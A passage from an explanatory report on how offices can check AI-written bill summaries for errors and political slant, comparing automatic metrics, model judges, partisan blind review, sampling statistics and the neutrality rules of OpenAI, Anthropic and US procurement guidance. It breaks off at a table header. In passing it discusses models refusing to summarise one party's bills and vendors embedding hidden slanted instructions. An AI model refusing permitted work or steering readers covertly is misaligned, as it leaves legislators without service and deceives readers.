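The order effect is the finding most likely to apply to a long bill, because it does not depend on anything specific to speeches. An office could test for it by moving a provision from the beginning of a bill to the middle and checking whether the summary still mentions it. If the summary omits it, summarising the bill section by section may help. The office would then have to check whether the opening provisions, which are often the most important, had lost detail, as the first speakers' speeches did.

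The party effect is harder to apply to summaries of bills, because a bill has no speakers for a model to favour, although the model may recognise a party's language in the text. The debate study's method would suit the longer papers that parliamentary libraries write, which report what the government, the opposition and interest groups think. A checker could reconstruct each group's position from the paper and compare it with what the group said.

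Equal and proportional shares also need a new definition when there is only one text. One could sort a bill's provisions by which side would want to mention them. In the invented voter identification bill, supporters would probably raise the photo requirement and the free card, while opponents would raise the end of same-day registration and the early start date. Summary B covers both of the supporters' provisions and neither of the opponents', so it fails whether the standard is equal or proportional shares.

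The two definitions give different results for a less even bill. Suppose supporters would mention 18 provisions and opponents only two, and the summary has room for four. Equal shares would give each side two. Proportional shares would give opponents less than half a provision, which might mean leaving out the case against the bill. Equal shares seem better here, but a sponsor could reply that they make two minor clauses look like half the bill. Ranking the provisions by importance before reading any summary would stop people from choosing a ranking that suits their verdict, though it would not remove this disagreement.

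The software that scored the news summaries should be tested on bill summaries before it is used on them. It was trained on journalism, so it could label a faithful summary as right-leaning because of statutory phrases such as "alien" or "unborn human being". Human readers could make the same mistake, but an office can ask them which words they objected to.

The ballot experiments probably apply well to members of the public reading about an unfamiliar bill. They apply less well to congressional staff, who usually know who sponsored a bill and what their party thinks of it. A slanted summary may influence staff more on minor bills, where the party has no position and nobody else in the office has read the text.

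## Methods for checking a summary against its source

Comparing thousands of summaries can reveal a model's average lean, but an office about to publish one summary also needs to check that summary against the bill. Software can do part of this check. It detects false statements more reliably than omissions, and it detects slant only if someone designs a test for it.

### Scores for faithfulness and coverage

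Two fractions measure how well a summary matches its source:

Faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary

Coverage = key provisions mentioned ÷ all key provisions in the bill

Here is another summary of the invented voter identification bill:

> The bill requires voters to show photo identification, whether they vote in person or by mail. The state must issue an identification card to anyone without one, and the card is free.

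This summary makes five claims: voters must show identification when voting in person, they must show it when voting by mail, the state must issue identification cards, anyone without identification can get a card, and the cards are free. The bill supports all of them except the one about voting by mail, so faithfulness is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. The summary mentions two of the bill's four provisions, so coverage is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

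Both scores depend on how the checker counts items. A checker who treated the sentence about the card as a single claim would count three claims, two of them supported, which gives a faithfulness score of 0.67. An office comparing two models should therefore split their summaries by the same rule. Both scores also weight every item equally, so a wrong effective date lowers the score no more than a wrong section number does.

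Neither score measures slant. Suppose two accurate summaries each leave out one provision:

| Provision left out | Faithfulness | Coverage | Supporters' provisions covered | Opponents' provisions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free identification card | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Repeal of same-day registration | 1.0 | 0.75 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The scores are identical, but omitting the card makes the bill look harsher, while omitting the repeal makes it look milder. Only the last two columns, which sort the provisions by the side that would probably mention them, show this difference.

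### Word overlap with a reference summary

The oldest automatic method counts the words that a model's summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. It doesn't use the bill itself. The usual measure is ROUGE. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with gaps. Researchers usually report an F-score, which is high only if the summary contains most of the reference's words and few others.

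*BillSum* (Kornilova and Eidelman, 2019) applied this method to legislation. It paired 22,218 congressional bills from 1993 to 2018 with their CRS summaries, and added 1,237 California bills. The collection covers only about a fifth of the congressional bills from those years because it leaves out near-duplicates, very short bills and very long ones.

Their software picked sentences from the bill until it reached 2,000 characters, and wrote none of its own. The best version scored 40.8 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, against 34.4 for the best of the older methods they tried. They also roughly estimated the highest possible score by giving the software the CRS summary while it chose sentences, which raised the score only to 45.1. A low score may therefore mean only that CRS analysts put the bill in their own words.

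A false sentence can also score higher than a true one. Suppose the reference summary is "The bill ends same-day registration," with "same-day" counted as one word. The false sentence "The bill keeps same-day registration" shares four of its five words with the reference and scores 0.8 on ROUGE-1. "Voters must register before election day" is correct but shares no words with the reference, so it scores zero.

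Lawyers' judgements confirm that ROUGE is a weak measure. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with lawyers' ratings of answers to questions about contracts. ROUGE's correlation with the lawyers' ratings of correctness was at most 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect correlation.

A reference summary may be wrong or incomplete. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 98 reference notes of medical consultations and found that every one differed from the transcript in at least one way that mattered. CRS summaries may well be more accurate, but they deliberately leave out a lot. Scoring a model against them will penalize it for mentioning a provision that CRS omitted and reward it for copying any slant in the CRS text.

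Researchers still use BillSum, but some no longer score summaries by their overlap with the reference. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continually training large models, uses another language model to compare each summary with the reference and score it for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and invented content, but not for neutrality.

### Splitting a summary into claims

A better check uses the bill itself:

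1. Split the summary into claims that can each be true or false on their own.
2. Find the passages in the bill, and in the law it amends, that bear on each claim.
3. Decide whether those passages support the claim.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total.

A language model can do all four steps. Older software does the third with a classifier trained to detect whether one text follows from another.

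Splitting a summary into small claims makes small errors visible. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) gives the example of a summary that mentions a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The witness's testimony supports the amount but never specifies life insurance. A reader who skimmed the transcript for "$10 million" would find the figure and miss the error.

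Splitting a text into separate claims also helps people agree on whether it is correct. In the study by Enguehard and colleagues, two legal experts agreed on correctness 77 per cent of the time when they rated whole answers, and 88 per cent of the time when they rated claims separated by software. Their agreement on relevance rose only from 53 to 54 per cent. Experts agree more easily on whether a claim is correct than on whether it matters, so an office should expect more trouble checking coverage than faithfulness.

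The automatic version of this method is less impressive. Its correctness scores correlated at 0.70 with lawyers' ratings on a public set of contracts, but at only 0.26 on contracts from Robin AI, the legal software company where several of the researchers worked. The public set included 20 answers that people had deliberately made wrong, which were probably easier to catch than natural mistakes. On the company's contracts, the method matched the lawyers' rating 95 per cent of the time, but most answers were correct, so a checker that approved everything would also have done well.

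Automatic checkers can give different scores to two summaries that mean the same thing. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o reword summaries without changing their meaning, then ran six checkers on both versions. The scores often changed, and several checkers did especially poorly on summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments. Even MiniCheck, one of the more stable checkers, did poorly when a positive statement was reworded as an equivalent negative one.

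Summary C, the one with loaded wording, contains this kind of negative. It says that the bill "bars people from voting in person unless they produce photo identification". A checker might give it a low score because of the negative, and could also penalise the plainer "voters may not vote in person without photo identification". An office might then mistake Summary C's low score for a sign that the checker had detected the slant.

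Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, tested checkers on 50 machine-written summaries of Canadian legal opinions that legal experts had labelled. They measured how often each checker scored a faithful summary above an unfaithful one, which guessing would do 50 per cent of the time. Scores ranged from about 56 to 77 per cent, with GPT-4o at 68. The lowest score came from a specialised fact-checking model that led a well-known benchmark of mostly shorter texts, so a high general ranking isn't a good enough reason for an office to choose a checker. The test was small and the models are now old, but an office would still need to try a newer checker on bills before relying on it.

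An office also has to decide how to combine the results. If nine sentences score 1 and the tenth scores 0, the average is 0.9, even if the false sentence gives the wrong effective date. Taking the lowest score instead would catch that error, but it makes the checker's own mistakes more costly. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the most accurate of the model judges disagreed with a human annotator about 10 to 14 per cent of sentences. At a 10 per cent error rate, with independent mistakes, a checker would misjudge at least one sentence in 65 per cent of ten-sentence summaries:

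1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Sentence scores are probably most useful for deciding which sentences an analyst should check first. But this method cannot detect omissions, and it treats "strips away" and "repeals" as the same claim.

### Asking questions

In another method, a model writes questions based on the summary, answers each one from the summary and again from the bill, and compares the answers. For summary A, the unfaithful one, the answer to "When does the bill take effect?" would be "after the next general election" from the summary and "60 days before the next general election" from the bill.

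If the questions are written from the bill instead, they test coverage. For example, the bill contains an answer to "What happens to same-day registration?", but summary B doesn't, because it leaves out the repeal. Farzi and colleagues describe a version for court cases that compares answers from a model's summary with answers from a human-written one. This version is convenient if a good human summary exists, but it can't test for anything the human summary left out.

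A quiz tests only what somebody thought to ask. An office could make use of this limit by having a supporter and an opponent of the bill each write five questions before they see the summary. If the summary contained answers to all of one person's questions but only two of the other's, the office would know where to look for slant. The quiz would still miss loaded wording, because it doesn't change the answers.

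Checking a summary by asking questions also causes problems when the summary explains current law, as Colorado recommends. A sentence about how people register now may be true and useful, but a checker given only the bill won't find the answer there and may flag the sentence as invented.

### A second model as judge

The cheapest method is to give a second language model the bill and the summary and ask it to judge the summary. The model can apply a long list of instructions, explain its decision and check thousands of summaries overnight.

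On legal text, its agreement with experts varies with the task. These results use different statistics, so the numbers can't be ranked against one another:

- In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a judge checked whether the sources cited in Chinese legal reports existed, supported the claim and applied to it. Its agreement with an expert was 0.82 on kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.
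- In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge with the official answer in front of it agreed with human raters on 88 per cent of answers about statutes. Nearly all the disagreements were cases where the judge was stricter.
- In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed 50 machine-written appeal judgments. The correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.77 for the verdict but only 0.45 for factual consistency.

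Judges seem to do best when they have the right passage to compare and a narrow question, such as "Does section 3 support this sentence?" rather than "Is this a fair summary?"

A judge may also be much better at ranking models than at assessing one summary. *CourtPressGER* (2025) tested machine-written press releases about German court decisions, and a judge's average scores for ten model set-ups closely matched human rankings, with a correlation of about 0.94. Such scores would help an office choose a model, but they don't show that the judge could find the false sentence in a particular press release, because errors about individual texts can cancel out in an average.

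A judge's agreement with humans also depends on which humans rated the summaries. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one judge's scores with two groups' ratings of the same 1,600 summaries. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with three experts, but between 0.03 and 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't answering at random and apparently valued different things from the experts. A judge that matched nonpartisan analysts could likewise fail to match Republican or Democratic readers, so an office should report the judge's agreement with each group.

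A judge's instructions can also cause errors. Two judges in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) agreed fairly well with experts on consistency with the source, but worse than chance on fluency. One possible reason is that the instructions penalised formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case. If an office told a judge to mark down loaded terms, the judge might penalise every summary of an immigration bill for using the statutory word "alien", even in brackets.

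### Omissions

A more serious weakness is that judges often fail to detect omissions. Fox and colleagues took accurate notes of medical consultations, planted one fault in each copy, and tested whether a judge scored the faulty copy below the original, which guessing would do half the time. Eight judge designs did so 79 to 94 per cent of the time when the fault was added or altered content, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when it was an omission.

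Telling the judge to look for omissions made it flag more notes, but did not make it much better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. Two designs that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40 to 42 per cent of the notes with omissions, but also 32 per cent of the complete ones. According to the researchers, this is because the question "is anything missing?" gives a model no text to examine.

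Detection worked better when a model first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each one appeared in the note. One version of this method caught 25 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of complete notes. Another caught 37 per cent and wrongly flagged 6 per cent. Both versions missed most of the notes with omissions and failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another.

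For bills, the same method would mean listing the provisions and looking for each in the summary. This should be easier than with a conversation, because a bill has numbered sections and rarely digresses. But a summary could mention "changes to voter registration" without saying that same-day registration ends, and a lenient checker might count the provision as covered. Farzi and colleagues use a three-point scale for this reason, giving 2 for a fact that is fully present, 1 for a partial mention and 0 for a missing one. An analyst would do best to concentrate on the partial mentions, since a vague phrase is an easy way to hide an unpopular provision.

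### Why bills are harder to check than most texts

All these methods assume that the checker has the whole source, but for many bills part of it is in another document. Suppose a bill reads, in full, "In section 12, strike 'may' and insert 'shall'." If section 12 says that county clerks may issue free identification cards, the bill guarantees voters a card. If it says that clerks may cancel the registration of people who haven't voted for five years, the bill requires them to cancel it. A checker with only the bill could not tell whether a summary describing either effect was true.

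Real bills are like this. Kornilova and Eidelman quote one that would insert "with the consent of the Governor of each State" and some other words into the Endangered Species Act. The sentence it changes governs how the federal government decides which species are endangered, so the bill would apparently give governors a veto, but a reader couldn't tell that from the inserted words alone.

The Congressional Research Service (2008) explains that a bill changes the text of an existing law only if it explicitly amends that law, but that a bill can also supersede a law implicitly. Implicit changes are harder to check because the checker has to find the conflicting law, whereas an explicit amendment names the section to look up.

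Finding the law a bill amends takes work even when the bill names it. The Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2020) notes that federal law has no single code. Bills amend the U.S. Code, the Statutes at Large (which collect laws as Congress passed them) and several other sources. The House's Comparative Print Suite has to find the right source before it can carry out a bill's instructions.

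*Executing United States Bills into Law* (Mador-Haim and Hershowitz, 2023), written by the tool's builders, reports that it could read 94.5 per cent of 194,151 amending instructions from the 2021–2022 Congress, but completed only 69 per cent. In about 12 per cent of cases it couldn't find the law, and in about 11 per cent it found the law but couldn't make the change. Errors in the bills caused some of those failures. For example, if a bill strikes the word "President" without adding "each place it appears", the word should occur only once in the passage, and the tool warns the user if it doesn't.

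CRS staff who write bill summaries already use this tool, according to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2025). An automatic checker could use its output too, and the tool has probably improved since 2022. But the checker would need a third verdict, besides "supported" and "unsupported", for claims that it can't check because the amended law is missing. Counting those claims as supported would inflate the scores for the hardest bills, while counting them as unsupported would make analysts waste time on correct sentences.

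### Matched-pair tests for slant

A matched-pair test can catch slant that the earlier checks may miss. To pair with the invented bill, testers could write one that removes a photo identification requirement and creates same-day registration, keeping the length, order of provisions and effective date the same. Reviewers then compare the model's summaries of the two bills, checking whether it mentioned corresponding provisions, put them in the same order, chose equally plain verbs, and explained current law in both or neither.

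A simpler version keeps the bill the same and changes only the sponsor's party. Any consistent difference between the summaries must come from the party label. This version can't detect bias in how the model treats the bill's content, so an office needs both versions.

One pair is weak evidence, because a model may summarise the same bill differently each time. The judges in the study by Fox and colleagues also changed their verdict on the same note about 7 per cent of the time. Testers should therefore use many pairs and summarise each bill several times to learn how much the text varies. If reviewers found a favoured side in each of 20 pairs, an even-handed model would favour each side about ten times. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, would happen by chance only about 4 per cent of the time, so it would be reasonable evidence of slant.

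Fair summaries of opposing bills can still differ. A summary of a bill that ends same-day registration may need to explain what people can do now, while a summary of a bill that creates it may not. Before counting a difference as bias, reviewers should ask whether it helps readers understand the bill. They should also watch for vagueness, because a model that described both bills as "modifying provisions relating to elections" would get a perfect score for symmetry.

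### Blind review and agreement between reviewers

Reviewers from opposing parties can catch problems with wording and emphasis that software misses. In a blind review, they don't know who or what wrote the summary, or which party sponsored the bill. They list the bill's main provisions before reading the summary. Then they mark missing provisions and words they consider loaded, and guess whether the writer supports the bill.

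The office should mix in a few summaries with known faults, such as B and C. If reviewers don't notice the missing repeal in B, their approval of the other summaries means little. Reviewers will sometimes recognise a famous bill or guess its sponsor from the contents, so the review is never completely blind.

Two reviewers can appear to agree more than they really do. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican each review 100 summaries:

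| | Republican flags slant | Republican finds none |
|---|---|---|
| **Democrat flags slant** | 5 | 5 |
| **Democrat finds none** | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, but mostly because slant is rare. Each flags 10 per cent, so chance alone would make them agree 82 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa removes this chance agreement:

Kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

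That is only moderate agreement, and each reviewer rejected half of the other's complaints. The ten summaries they disagreed about are worth examining. If the five that only the Democrat complained about all concern Republican bills, and the five that only the Republican complained about all concern Democratic ones, the reviewers may be reacting to the bills instead of the summaries. Or each may be noticing omissions that the other doesn't care about.

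Written criteria can help graders agree on which details are important. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of medical details without written criteria, the models' kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.18. With criteria, kappa was 0.66, although the second test used a different pair of models and more details. An office could write similar criteria for provisions, for example by ranking a provision as important if it creates a crime, ends a right or changes who qualifies for a benefit.

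High agreement doesn't prove that a summary is neutral. Two reviewers from the same party might miss the same slant, and two from opposing parties might both miss a slant that affects a small party or a group neither represents. The office should calculate agreement within each party as well as between them. If Democrats agree with one another and Republicans agree with one another, but the two groups disagree, averaging their scores would hide the split between the parties.

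### How many summaries to check

An office can't have people check every summary, so it needs to know what it can conclude from a sample. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 summaries and an error rate of 1 per cent, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So if reviewers find no errors in 300 summaries, the office can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent.

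The shortcut is called the rule of three: with no errors in *n* summaries, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n*.

| Summaries checked, no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

A limit of 1 per cent still allows up to about 54 bad summaries a year at CRS's fiscal 2025 output. The rule applies only when reviewers find no errors. If they find one error in 300 summaries, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent, and if they find two, it rises to about 2.1 per cent.

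The rule optimistically assumes that reviewers catch every error. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in draft messages to patients. If reviewers of bill summaries caught a quarter, finding no errors in 300 would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 4 per cent, not 1. An office could plant known errors in the sample to measure its reviewers' detection rate and correct the limit.

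The sample must also be random. A sample of short bills that name post offices would probably have a very low error rate, but that rate would be no guide to the accuracy of a summary of a disputed immigration bill. Contested bills are a small share of the total, so an office should sample them separately. To put an upper limit of 1 per cent on the error rate for each party's bills, it would need 300 summaries without errors from each party.

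Proving that a model treats the parties differently requires checking many more summaries. If 4 per cent of the summaries of one party's bills had errors and 6 per cent of the other's did, reviewers would need to check roughly 1,900 summaries for each party to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Matched pairs of bills usually require far fewer, because the two bills in each pair are nearly the same, which removes most of the variation found between ordinary bills.

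## Political neutrality rules written for AI models

A reviewer who tests summaries for slant needs a rule to test them against. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government have all written rules on political neutrality for language models, and the two companies have also published tests of their own products. Nobody wrote these rules for bill summaries, so an office that buys a model has to work out how they would apply.

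### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, which the company calls a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

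"Faithfulness" here means faithfulness to human intent, or doing what the person wants. This can conflict with faithfulness to the bill when a sponsor's aide wants a flattering summary.

Objectivity is still a strong default in OpenAI's Model Spec. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that preference from what they seem to want to hear, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The update also covers how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand what someone wants. A model may therefore have a record of a staffer's work on Republican talking points, but it should still write the same summary that a Democrat would get. An office could test this by requesting the same summary after each of several different conversations.

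The version from a year earlier, OpenAI (2025), has detailed rules relevant to summaries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The older wording is probably still a fair guide, although OpenAI has since retired most of its guidance on style.

The 2025 rules forbid a model from steering people through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". They also count it as lying to deliberately withhold information that would materially change someone's understanding. Summary B of the invented voter identification bill, which leaves out the end of same-day registration, might break both rules, but a reviewer can't tell from the text, because the first rule applies to a model pursuing "an agenda of its own" and the second to deliberate withholding. Pennsylvania's rule that readers should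 not be able to discern the analyst's opinion is easier to test because it depends only on readers' impressions.

The model should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting directly or citing a source. This rules out "a mere 60 days" in summary C, but the model could still open with North Carolina's "An act to restore confidence in government" if it put the phrase in quotation marks.

The rule on proportion is harder to apply. When a topic has several perspectives, the model should divide its attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". This rule suits a question about climate science, but a bill's provisions don't have evidential support. If polls showed that most people favoured photo identification, a model could read the rule as a reason to give more space to the provisions supporters like, and an opponent would reasonably call the summary slanted.

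Two of OpenAI's examples are more useful than the general rules. One is a simple matched-pair test, in which a model must give the same mark to identical proofs of Pythagoras' theorem from students called Mike and Maria. In the other, a user asks about a one-sentence definition of the electoral college and hints that the definition is bad. The approved answer calls the definition accurate, then lists what a fuller one could include. This separates faithfulness from coverage, as a reviewer of summaries should.

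The Model Spec also allows slant that readers of a summary might never detect. In one example, the model follows a developer's instruction to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI wants tighter limits where people expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT, but it gives other developers broad latitude. The seller of a bill-summarising tool could add a slanted instruction that customers never see, so an office should ask for the tool's full instructions before buying it.

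OpenAI does not present the Model Spec as a description of how its models currently behave. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

### OpenAI's test of political bias

In October 2025 OpenAI described how it measures bias, in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions: a neutral one, mildly liberal and conservative ones, and emotionally charged liberal and conservative ones. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. It looks for five faults:

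- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The worst-case scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while charged ones produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions had the largest effect.

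The questions themselves may partly explain that last result. In one published pair on immigration, the mildly liberal question is why conservatives oppose immigrants coming across the southern border, while the mildly conservative one is about the biggest costs of an open border. A model could treat both sides fairly and still answer these differently, because they call for different information. If the charged questions are similarly uneven, part of the gap comes from how OpenAI wrote them.

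OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most answers have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If one answer in 1,000 were political (an invented figure), an overall rate of 0.01 per cent would mean bias in a tenth of them:

0.0001 ÷ 0.001 = 0.1

Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argues that OpenAI never defines bias. The five faults OpenAI tests for amount to a rough definition, but the first two concern how a model treats the person asking, which hardly matters in a bill summary. The fourth, uneven coverage, matters most for summaries, and it was among the three most common faults OpenAI found. The published examples are all questions rather than documents to summarise, so a good score doesn't show that a model would mention both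 sides' provisions.

### Anthropic's rules and test

Anthropic's constitution sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. A reviewer would struggle to check a summary against a virtue, but Anthropic has also described more specific aims for training.

*Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* quotes part of a list of traits that Anthropic wants Claude to have. One is to answer so that a reader could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Anthropic rewards the model during training for answers that fit these traits. Pennsylvania's rule for its bill analysts has almost the same aim, and an office could test both in the same way.

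According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic's broader goal is "political even-handedness", which means treating competing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". Equal depth differs from OpenAI's standard of proportional attention, and the two would produce different summaries of a bill that gives one side many more provisions to mention than the other.

Anthropic has reported political bias results for each of its models since February 2025, using pairs of prompts. In the version of the test it released that November, each pair has one prompt with a left-leaning perspective and one with a right-leaning perspective, and a model grades the two answers. The grader also checks for refusals and whether answers acknowledge opposing perspectives. The test has 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics, according to *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*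 (Stephen's Lighthouse).

| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

These models are all more than a year old. The scores also don't show whether the failures favoured one party. If most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures did, it would score the same as a model whose failures were evenly split, but it would be much less suitable for a legislature.

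A Claude model graded the answers, so Anthropic repeated part of the test, using 250 prompts, with GPT-5 as the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes this check. The two graders' results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked. A grader of bill summaries could make the same mistake by passing a vague summary.

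Anthropic's bias test covers only US politics and single exchanges, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). An aide could push a summary towards one side over three revisions without any single request looking partisan, and a test of single exchanges would miss that.

### The US government's "unbiased AI" principles

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The guidance for carrying it out is the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), dated 11 December, three weeks after the deadline. It repeats the order's two principles:

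- **Truth-seeking.** Models must be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, and must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

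The guidance applies to executive agencies, so it doesn't bind Congress or CRS. An agency that used a model to summarise pending bills would have to follow it.

The neutrality principle has two large gaps. It bans only intentional partisan judgements, but a model can pick up one side's vocabulary from its training text without anyone intending it. It also makes an exception for judgements that are accessible to the user, which could permit a slanted summariser as long as the user could read its instructions. Disclosing the instructions helps careful readers, but most people who read a summary won't look them up.

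What counts as bias is also disputed. Axios points out that the order's definition favours the government's own position on contentious subjects such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Legislative offices serve both parties, so they can't define neutrality as agreement with whoever is in power.

Agencies check compliance mainly through paperwork. They must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, technical documentation such as a model card, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They may also ask for the instructions built into the product, changes made by resellers, and the results of bias tests, including those that use pairs of political prompts. The guidance sets no passing score. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

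The Office of Management and Budget's guidance mentions summaries only in a footnote, where the office says it expects truth-seeking to matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. Both would matter for a tool that summarises a disputed bill.

The guidance is stronger on correction, because an agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a confirmed breach. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to add these requirements to their purchasing policies, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for its own contracts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

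### How these rules compare with the legislative manuals

| | Legislative manuals | AI developers | US procurement guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Oregon requires penalties and dates but doesn't define "important" | Proportional attention (OpenAI) or equal depth (Anthropic) | No specific rule |
| Wording | Oregon lists verbs and limits adjectives | No subjective terms outside quotations and citations (OpenAI) | "Neutral, nonpartisan" |
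| Effects | Legal effects are allowed, and Oregon bans predictions | Arguments about consequences are allowed if balanced (OpenAI) | No separate rule for predictions |
| Uncertainty | Little guidance for short summaries | State assumptions and doubts (OpenAI) | Acknowledge incomplete or contradictory information |
| Correction | Oregon's Senate requires a corrected summary with the changes marked | No procedure for a published summary | Users report faults, and vendors must respond |

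The manuals cover small decisions that the developers' rules leave to the model. Under Oregon's manual, for example, a drafter writes "directs" for a duty, puts the effective date at the end and leaves out the sponsor's motives. Two models could both follow the Model Spec and still write very different summaries, one limited to legal changes and the other full of carefully balanced predictions.

The AI rules are better on matters that rarely arise with a salaried analyst, such as what to do when a user wants a one-sided text and whether refusal can be a form of bias. OpenAI argues that declining to discuss a polarising topic implicitly endorses the status quo. A model that refused to summarise abortion bills, or refused one party's bills more often, would leave some members without summaries, as CRS's backlog does.

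The rules for AI models also handle uncertainty better than the legislative rules do. Oregon's drafters have a rule about adjectives but none about admitting that they can't tell what a clause means. Both companies have also published tests with scores, which no legislative office appears to have done for its own summaries.

### Whether political neutrality is possible

Many critics think complete neutrality is impossible, and the House of Commons Library also doubts that complete impartiality is possible. Any summary leaves something out, and deciding what to leave out requires a view of what matters. Missouri's judges couldn't agree on what mattered even in a short initiative. The example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero for bias.

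Sticking to the facts isn't enough to make a model politically neutral because, as Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, there are many ways to deceive people using only true facts. Stray considers "objectivity" too incoherent to be a useful concept. Stray also rejects training a model to have no effect on what people believe, because such a model would lie to stop people from changing their minds.

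If a summariser dropped its claim to neutrality and stated its politics openly, as some people conclude it should, that would be honest, but a legislature would then need at least two official summaries of each bill, and its members would have no shared account of what the bill does.

The better reply is that people can use a standard to rank drafts even if no draft can fully meet it. A reader can tell that Summary C is less neutral than the version that follows Oregon's rules without having seen a perfectly neutral summary. The same is true of accuracy. No office can promise that 5,000 summaries contain no errors, but it can count the errors and reduce them.

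Stray proposes a way to measure progress, called maximum equal approval. An answer should win approval from as many people as possible on each side, in the sense that they think it fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. Suppose an office shows three drafts to readers from both parties, with these invented results:

| Draft | Democrats who call it fair | Republicans who call it fair |
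|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 55% |
| 2 | 72% | 70% |
| 3 | 45% | 45% |

Draft 1 has the best result with either party but a gap of 30 points between them. Read strictly, only draft 3 meets the definition, because its percentages are equal, even though most readers in both parties dislike it. Draft 2 is clearly better. An office should therefore allow a small gap. It would need to anyway, because with 200 readers from each party, a gap of up to about nine points could arise by chance.

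Readers who don't know the bill may approve a false summary, so the office should check faithfulness before asking for approval. If partisans learn that their disapproval can block a summary, some will withhold approval no matter what the summary contains.

These are reasons to combine approval with other tests. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that instructions to be neutral can also help, but an office still has to decide what those instructions should contain.

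### A draft specification for bill summaries

The specification below is a new, untested draft that does not come from any legislature or company. The first 11 clauses are for the model, and the last is for the office that runs it.

| Clause | Reason for it | How to check it |
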